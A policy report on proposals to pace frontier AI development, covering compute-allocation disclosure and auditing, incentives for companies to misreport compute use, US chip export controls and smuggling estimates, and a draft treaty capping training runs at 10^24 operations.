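The main worry behind pacing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. At the end of July 2026, employees of American AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people from every leading US company signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not specify what the limits should be.

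About a week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, suggested four options in *How to pace the US frontier*:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on outside customers.
- Minimum shares, such as 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes.
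- An age limit on the models a company uses for its own AI research, for example nine months since the end of training.
- A ceiling on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, as estimated by independent assessors.

The group would pick either the minimum shares or the age limit. It considers the risk ceiling the best rule in principle but the hardest to carry out and the easiest for a hostile government to abuse. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but they agree that it should start at roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their software engineers than give up AI.

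Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, he wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with China. The companies would need an antitrust waiver, because rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on that risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

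On 30 November Amodei added an outline of legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* (2026) lists its main elements, including risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Amodei still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

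### What binds companies in December 2026

No law in force appears to limit the share of compute that a company may spend on new capabilities. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a federal agency would have little authority to impose a limit without a new law, because no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation.

Companies' measures so far have been voluntary. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic also bars any new model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks they have given less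 access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

A company can drop a voluntary measure when a rival pulls ahead. OpenAI's safety framework has said since 2025 that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. Google has not slowed down, and by Freedom Bunker's count it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

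A binding limit would need an act of Congress. After the November elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. But President Trump opposes any binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

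### A disclosure system for compute

The most concrete plan came on 17 November, when Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that auditors verify the disclosures, and that companies then move compute away from capabilities research. The same disclosures could support both a rule that only requires reporting and a rule that sets a limit.

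Each company would log every job that runs on its machines and the GPU-hours it uses (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour). The log would include who started the job, when it ran, which chips it ran on and, for research jobs, the code and data. Because companies use several kinds of chip, they would convert the totals into a common unit such as H100-equivalents.

The company would then classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, and training stronger models. It also includes the company's own use of AI to help with any of these, and any work that advances both safety and capabilities.

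The company would publish, perhaps every two weeks, the share of compute in each category, its methods and its estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it used, so a project that used a tenth of the compute in that pool would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 30. An independent auditor would check the whole disclosure.

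The plan's example shows one company before and after a limit. Larsen and Dean's blog version (2026) of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* gives the figures as percentages of all compute.

| Use of compute | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers (other work) | 19 | 51 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
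| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The 66 per cent figure is illustrative but plausible. Epoch AI infers from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent 4.1 billion dollars on computing for research and training and 2.7 billion on serving customers, so research and training took about 60 per cent of the two combined.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress they expect once AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and would use it to prepare a more durable agreement. They say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

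Part of the system already exists as a voluntary practice. In September, Anthropic began publishing how it allocates its compute, how much AI leads its research, and how well people oversee its AI agents. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects these numbers to shift if the industry coordinates on the pace of AI development.

### Why a limit makes the report worth falsifying

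Without a limit, a company that spends 66 per cent of its compute on new capabilities loses little by publishing that number. It might prefer that rivals did not know, but it can carry on as before. If the law caps the share at 20 per cent, the company would admit a violation by reporting 66, and could continue research that it would otherwise have to stop by falsely reporting 20.

The decision rule gives the difference in dollars. Suppose the 450-million-dollar model from the worked example would take its developer over the limit. The developer could train it in its own declared data centre and record the work under another heading. Because the run would not have to be scattered across small sites, the stealth penalty s could be close to 1 instead of 3. The table uses s = 1 and keeps the other values, with money in millions of dollars.

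| | Hidden sites (s = 3) | Mislabelled work in declared facilities (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from evading | 57 | 257 |
| Payoff from evading if secrecy halves the model's value | −123 | 77 |
| Chance of detection above which obeying pays more | 21.5% | 64.5% |
| Fine above which obeying pays more, at a 20% chance of detection | 50 | 1,050 |

A developer that obeys the limit earns 50 million, about 200 million less than one that mislabels. Mislabelling would still pay if secrecy halved the model's value. Under a rule that only requires disclosure, an honest developer earns 348 million and one that mislabels earns 257 million, so mislabelling costs the developer 91 million.

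Secrecy may not reduce a model's value much under a limit on the share of compute spent on new capabilities. Such a limit does not forbid any particular model, so a developer that mislabels its research can sell the result openly, unless the model is implausibly good for the amount of research declared. By contrast, a developer that trains at a hidden site has to explain where its model came from before it can sell it.

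These numbers depend on the assumption that s is about 1. False records take effort to maintain, and a company that restricts who knows about a project will probably run it less well. But both effects should be small compared with the losses from training across scattered sites.

Dean and Larsen accept that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would put it under "significant adversarial pressure". They argue that additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that declared 20 per cent under a 20 per cent limit could be using 26 per cent on capabilities, which is 30 per cent more than the limit allows.

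That would weaken the limit without making it useless. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, assumes that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took, so progress depends on the logarithm of research compute. On that assumption, a rise from 20 to 26 per cent would undo about a fifth of the effect of the cut from 66 to 20 per cent. The estimate of 6 per cent has not been tested on a real company with a reason to cheat, so the true error could be considerably larger.

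### How companies could misreport, and what would stop them

Lifland describes two ways a company can cheat: by giving auditors a false account of the compute they can see, or by doing forbidden work on compute they cannot see. An auditor therefore has to check the company's whole inventory of chips as well as its accounts of how it uses them. Even the inventory can be hard to define. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, considers it debatable whether that compute belongs in the developers' totals.

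The same problem affects rules that don't mention shares of compute. If a new model may not do AI research for its first 90 days, auditors must confirm that none of the company's internal jobs are using it and that the company isn't getting the same research done through outsiders. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

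Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify capabilities work without explicit deception, which is one of the problems that worry them most. If a project might count as either safety or capabilities research, and only one label keeps the company under its limit, managers will tend to choose that label. This resembles the "avoision" that Yew and colleagues describe under the EU's AI Act. An honest mistake is also harder to punish than a hidden data centre, so F, the fine in the decision rule, is lower.

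A broad definition of capabilities work would leave less room for such choices. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that advances capabilities. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but it would leave no compute for safety research or customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore allow exceptions, and suggest removing those for narrow safety research and product development if auditors find them too hard to judge.

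Publication can also deter cheating by making it less valuable. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a company publishes the code and results of the safety research that counts towards its minimum share. If it used that share for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. In the example, mislabelling stops being profitable once the hidden value of the model falls from 450 million dollars to about 191 million. Publishing everything would discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, since rivals would see them. The group would therefore allow some exceptions and start with a minimum of about 5 per cent.

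Reports from staff may be the best way to detect mislabelled projects, as they are for hidden runs. If each employee who knew of a mislabelled project had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, about 207 of them would raise the chance of discovery to 64.5 per cent, the level at which obeying becomes rational. A project large enough to matter could easily involve that many people. The AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify compute shares if the government imposed harsh penalties. But staff who believe the label is right would have nothing to report, so whistleblowers would do more to expose deliberate fraud than gradual relabelling.

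The penalty also depends on where the company publishes its figures. Dean and Larsen would begin with the safety plans that California's SB 53 requires, where the maximum fine is 1 million dollars per violation. Even if every two-weekly report counted as a separate violation, a year of false reports would cost at most 26 million dollars, while the example requires a penalty of 1,050 million. They want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as the company's financial reports. They also expect a chief executive who has to sign such a report to check the company's figures more carefully, which could uncover projects that the leadership did not know about.

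### Doubts about whether pacing is needed or enforceable

Tim Fist and Saif Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that takes the letter's concerns seriously but does not support a general slowdown. They find good evidence that AI companies are moving towards full automation of AI research, but much weaker evidence about how much it would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if the government regulates badly. They recommend preparing for pacing through transparency rules and better verification technology.

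The Institute for Progress wants limits, if they become necessary, to apply only after automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. The limits would then give companies reason to move resources to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Waiting for the threshold would spare companies a limit that may prove unnecessary. But it would also give a company close to the threshold a reason to understate how far it had automated its research, in addition to any reason it had to mislabel its compute.

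Others doubt that such a limit can be enforced. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, contrasts AI with the arms treaties of the Cold War, which limited missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. However, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors can verify now or soon. The objection is strongest against remote monitoring, and embedded auditors would answer much of it. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cautions that checking only high-level totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, would probably not be enough.

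Limits on results would avoid the problem of labels if somebody could measure the results. In *ModelTalk*, by Schneider, Lambert and Sun, Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models, which measures how well they predict text. A company could not easily relabel that number, but it could still withhold its best model from the test, so auditors would need to know which models it had.

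Mowshowitz questions how strong the audits would be. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy. He infers that a company could satisfy the letter of a disclosure law while revealing little, and he doubts that the law could make risk reports hard for an unwilling company to game. Dean and Larsen's plan is less vulnerable to this problem because the auditor would check records of particular jobs as well as the company's description of its policy.

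Some critics worry more about the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over AI. He also said that rules only rich laboratories can afford would let those laboratories shut out newcomers. The AI Futures Project shares part of this concern. It thinks compute shares are harder to abuse than risk assessments, because an official who wanted to punish one company could more easily distort a judgement than a percentage.

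### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to a limit in the United States is that China would not adopt one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated that the United States led by six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Rodriguez (2026) in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's essay. The *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

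ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not draw on American work. These companies learn from the outputs of American models and from published techniques, and they buy training material cheaply once American companies have moved on. If American progress slows, they have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

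American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months on past trends. If they cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of their compute and Chinese laboratories changed nothing, that advantage would fall to roughly fivefold. Assuming the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, it would then be about seven months. Chinese laboratories currently make up about six and a half months by copying. The remaining lead would therefore be small unless they gained less time by copying a slower leader, as ChinaTalk expects.

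The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, and notes that the government could lift the limit if China came close. It also argues that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services, so a faster race might mostly let China steal more capable models sooner.

Fear of China could weaken enforcement as well as support for the rule. A government that thinks even a month's delay matters has little reason to search thoroughly for mislabelled research at its own leading companies. If the chance of detection in the example fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the developer would earn about 327 million dollars by mislabelling, nearly as much as the 348 million it would earn with no limit.

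## US export controls on AI chips and computing services

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies. No other prohibition on AI compute has such a long record of evasion. Unlike a compute cap, these export controls restrict hardware rather than training runs. A Chinese company that obtains banned chips therefore needs to hide only how it got them, and can use them in an ordinary data centre and sell the resulting model openly.

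### From chips to computing services

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that drafted the 2024 reporting rule, requires a licence to export chips above certain performance limits. For the best chips, it has generally presumed that it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese buyers, so in practice the requirement works as a ban on those sales.

The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower links to comply. In October 2023 BIS switched to performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever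 the company operates. BIS restated this rule in May 2026 after doubts about whether Chinese firms' units in countries such as Malaysia could buy the chips (Quartz, 2026). In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need, to the controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

The United States has since both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and it lifted the restriction in July. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. In January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case, on conditions that include sufficient supply for American buyers and independent testing in the United States, according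 to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Chinese government restricted imports of the H20 and told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect China's own chip industry.

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent the banned chips in foreign data centres. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Most of this renting was therefore legal avoidance rather than evasion. It became the largest channel for access to the chips, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which argues that the United States has room to slow AI down. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most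 of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers, planning to take the trained model home.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 a BIS rule extended the controls to remote use. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. At about 10^15 operations a second each, 750 H100s would need 100 days at full speed to perform 6.5 × 10^24 operations, and real runs are slower. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for a run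 of a few times 10^24 operations, but a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take most of a year.

Operators cannot escape the rule by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single pooled resource, and it covers customers elsewhere who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule treats an exporter who cannot get enough information about a data centre's customers as knowing that the chips will serve Chinese companies. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, says the text does not specify whether the 12 million limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to all of them together, each company could rent far fewer than 750 chips.

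Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and AnJie Broad stresses that applying by then is not enough. BIS will decide case by case, and an operator still waiting for a decision on that date would be in the same position as one that had been refused. Operators that continue without a licence risk being fined, losing their chip supplies and being added to the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not serve without permission.

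It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it doubted whether it already had that power. BIS now says that its older controls always applied when a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. If the courts accept that reading, some of the earlier renting was evasion. Holland & Knight reports that BIS has advised companies that broke the older controls to come forward.

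### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has the most detailed estimate of smuggling, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and roughly 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate excludes rented chips located outside China.

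Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It first counted chips leaving lawful supply chains, using cases from indictments and press investigations that totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After discounting unproven claims and assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total, it estimated 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely yearly sales and got 700,000.

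The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI varied between 10 and 80 per cent, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It also depends on two cases that together account for almost 90 per cent of the chips in the diversion list. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres, Bloomberg reported, held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* reports that in the Supermicro case American prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought 2.5 billion dollars' worth of servers, but identify only about 510 million dollars' worth as sent to China. Epoch AI assumed that at least half of the purchases were diverted.

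Other estimates agree, partly because they share sources. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports the center's median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI borrowed parts of the CNAS model, and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS study to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Trade statistics offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only 0.6 billion dollars' worth to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

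In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher figure, estimating that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis did not publish a chip count or explain how it arrived at the total. The conversion assumes that the chips alone draw the 1.5 gigawatts, so the number of chips would be smaller if that figure also covers servers and cooling.

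Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and puts diversion at less than half of one per cent in recent court cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Court cases cover only what prosecutors can prove, so this figure does not contradict an estimate of 3 per cent of the world's computing power, but it does show that little of the trade has reached court.

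The prosecutions so far concern suppliers and middlemen. American authorities charged three people over the Supermicro servers in March 2026 and arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer in October 2026 over shipments worth more than $300 million. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. None of the accused in these cases is a Chinese AI developer, and most of the charges have not gone to trial.

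### Why buyers paid the smugglers

Smuggled chips cost more than lawful ones, but scattered training would add far more to the cost. Epoch AI lists one deal in which chips with a list price of $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. It says resale prices can run 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. These markups imply a stealth penalty of roughly 1.3 to 2, or less when the total includes electricity and staff, which cost the same either way.

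The table applies this to the 450-million-dollar model, whose open run costs 100 million. H is 450 and p is zero, on the assumption that the developer can sell the model openly and American authorities cannot take it away.

| Route | Cost multiple (s) | Payoff, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips abroad (lawful on BIS's earlier advice) | 1 | 350 |
| Smuggled chips, low mark-up | 1.3 | 320 |
| Smuggled chips, high mark-up | 2 | 250 |
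| Permitted alternative | – | 50 |
| Run scattered across small sites, as at 10^25 operations | 4.3 | 20 |

Even at the high mark-up, smuggling earns the developer five times as much as obeying. If a quarter of the chips were also lost on the way and the developer still had to pay for them, the payoff would be about 183 million dollars. Obeying would become the better choice only once smuggled hardware cost four times the lawful price. The developer bears the smugglers' risk of punishment only through that price, as in the drug model of Becker and colleagues.

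The table also shows why buyers of smuggled chips have not needed to hide their training. Every case Epoch AI lists involves diverted or resold chips, and none involves a training run hidden across scattered sites. China does not forbid selling controlled chips, and a developer there gains nothing by training at many small sites if it can put all its chips in one building. These cases are therefore good evidence that firms will pay to escape a prohibition, but they do not test Rahman's estimates of the cost of scattered training.

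Punishment does little to deter the developers themselves. The harshest penalty the United States can easily impose on a company in China is adding it to the Entity List, and this threat is weaker against a company already listed. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, has been on the list since January 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*. Companies that still rent computing from foreign data centres have more to lose from punishment.

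The chips that China could lawfully buy were a poor alternative to smuggled ones because they were expensive for their performance. Before the April 2025 restriction, Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s, or around $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Smuggled H100s in the deals Epoch AI lists cost around $50,000 each, so a buyer who wanted raw computing speed paid less on the black market. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of smuggling, since the H20 was more useful for running trained models than its speed suggests.

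According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms also bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 that fall just under the export limits. This is avoidance, like training a model just below a compute threshold. It shows that much of the demand would go to lawful products if they were good enough.

Chinese-made chips were a worse substitute for training. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that many developers shared the supply and that defects were common, which makes large training runs much harder.

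Smuggling seems to have responded to changes in which chips China could buy lawfully. The Financial Times reported that more than a billion dollars' worth of chips entered China illegally between April and July 2025, while the H20 was restricted. After Washington lifted the restriction, demand on the black market appeared to fall. This fits Becker's point about lawful income. The evidence is thin, though, because Nvidia's newer and much more desirable B200 was reaching smugglers in the same months, and Epoch AI doesn't know whether the black market recovered when China's own restrictions kept H20 sales from resuming.

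### What the controls achieved

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones mostly lie between three and nine months. Mozilla put the gap for models with freely downloadable parameters at three to six months in September 2026, and Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The nine-month figure is that article's estimate of where the gap may go, not a measurement.

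Compute alone, at the American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage, would put Chinese models about 13 months behind. If the lag again grows with the logarithm of the advantage R, it is

13 × log(R) / log(16) months.

By this estimate, if smuggled chips are a third of China's compute, removing them would raise R from 16 to 24 and the lag from 13 months to about 15. At the top of Epoch AI's range, where more than half of China's compute is smuggled, removing them would add somewhat over three months to the lag. The estimate is crude because it assumes all Chinese compute is used for model development and leaves out rented chips. But it shows why smuggling on this scale can be very profitable for individual firms and still narrow the national gap only a little.

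Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, appears to have helped more. 80,000 Hours cites an Institute for Progress estimate that it closes about half of the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. This matches the formula, in which cutting R from 16 to 4 reduces the lag from 13 months to 6.5. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation.

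The controls do not account for all of the compute gap between US and Chinese AI companies. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

The delay of Zhipu's flagship model shows how easily the effects of compute rules can be confused with those of safeguards against distillation. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but Reuters reported on the 26th that it was delayed. In the Business Times version of the story, one of Reuters' unnamed sources said that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The same source said that the new rule on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware later attributed the delay to reduced access to chips, but the rule had been in force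 for only a week by the time of the Reuters report, so it can explain little of the delay up to then.

Moonshot depends more directly on foreign data centres because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. The company has not said publicly how the rule will affect it. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual gap between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and that Kimi K4 might be delayed until around mid-2027. This is a worst-case forecast, and BIS may still license some of the data centres Moonshot uses.

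Action against distillation hurts Chinese developers sooner than limits on renting compute, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, the later refinement that produces intermediate releases. Rental limits affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships, so their main effects should appear in 2027. Chip shortages also make finished models slower to use. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it had to acknowledge complaints that the model was very slow.

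Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. The opinion article in the Hindustan Times cited Zhipu's GLM-4.5, a strong model released about six months after the company was added to the Entity List, as proof that restrictions fail. This is weak evidence, since Zhipu might have built a better model with more chips. The longer-term argument about China's chip industry is stronger. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to supply restrictions. Better Chinese chips would raise A, the value of the permitted alternative, so firms would have less reason to smuggle and the controls would hold them back less.

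### Who the rental rule can deter

The November rule makes smuggling more attractive to Chinese developers by closing the most profitable lawful route in the table, which was worth 350 million dollars. Without that route, they gain 250 or 320 million dollars if they use smuggled chips and 50 million if they comply. Action against distillation has a similar effect because it also reduces what they gain by complying.

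For the companies that own the data centres, losing American supplies could cost far more than one Chinese customer is worth, because an operator in Malaysia or Norway needs Nvidia's next chips to stay in business. A licensed developer faces the same pressure because it needs future approvals. BIS also says it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). An earlier threat of this kind had some effect. After Washington considered limiting chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, 80,000 Hours reports. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere.

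Within days of the rule taking effect, The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Moonshot has since stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe, where the rule also applies, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether their processors could train its models.

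## A proposed treaty that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy or rent, but a company with enough chips may train any model it likes. A draft treaty from MIRI, the nonprofit where Rahman works, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* because they fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. The treaty would hold development back until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will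 for the treaty does not exist yet.

### What the draft would require

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. At first these two would be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the registers and inspections.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
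| Further training, above 10^23 operations, of a model that already existed | Forbidden |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, on site |
| Training run below 10^22 operations | Free |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | The government must register it within 120 days and keep it in a monitored facility |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or weakens verification | Monitored or banned |

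The treaty's limit is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from the end of 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them on monitored chips, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster needs about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. They considered two years "somewhat impractical" for someone trying to exceed the 10^24 limit on unregistered hardware.

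### Why slow training becomes worthwhile

Whether two years is impractical depends on how fast everyone else is moving. Hardware and software improve during a run, so a long run can lose to one that starts later with better equipment. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a deadline D and buys all its hardware at time t. If the effective compute it can afford grows at a yearly rate g, the run performs

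C(t) = C₀ × e^(gt) × (D − t)

effective operations. Waiting makes the hardware better and leaves less time to use it. The total is greatest where g(D − t) − 1 = 0, so the best length for a run is

T = 1/g.

The rate g is the sum of the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for hardware efficiency (operations per dollar), software efficiency (how little compute a given result takes) and spending on AI.

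Rahman applies the formula to today's conditions and to a world under the treaty. The treaty is meant to stop progress, but after corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumes it would only slow progress.

| | Today | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency, growth factor per year | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| Software efficiency, growth factor per year | 3 | 1.5 |
| Spending, growth factor per year | 3.5 | 1.03 |
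| Sum of the logarithms (g) | 2.67 | 0.49 |
| Longest worthwhile run (1/g) | 4.5 months | 740 days |

The treaty would make a two-year training run sensible, which it is not today. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore protects less than it seems to, because an unregistered cluster needs two years to reach 10^24 operations, just under the 740 days.

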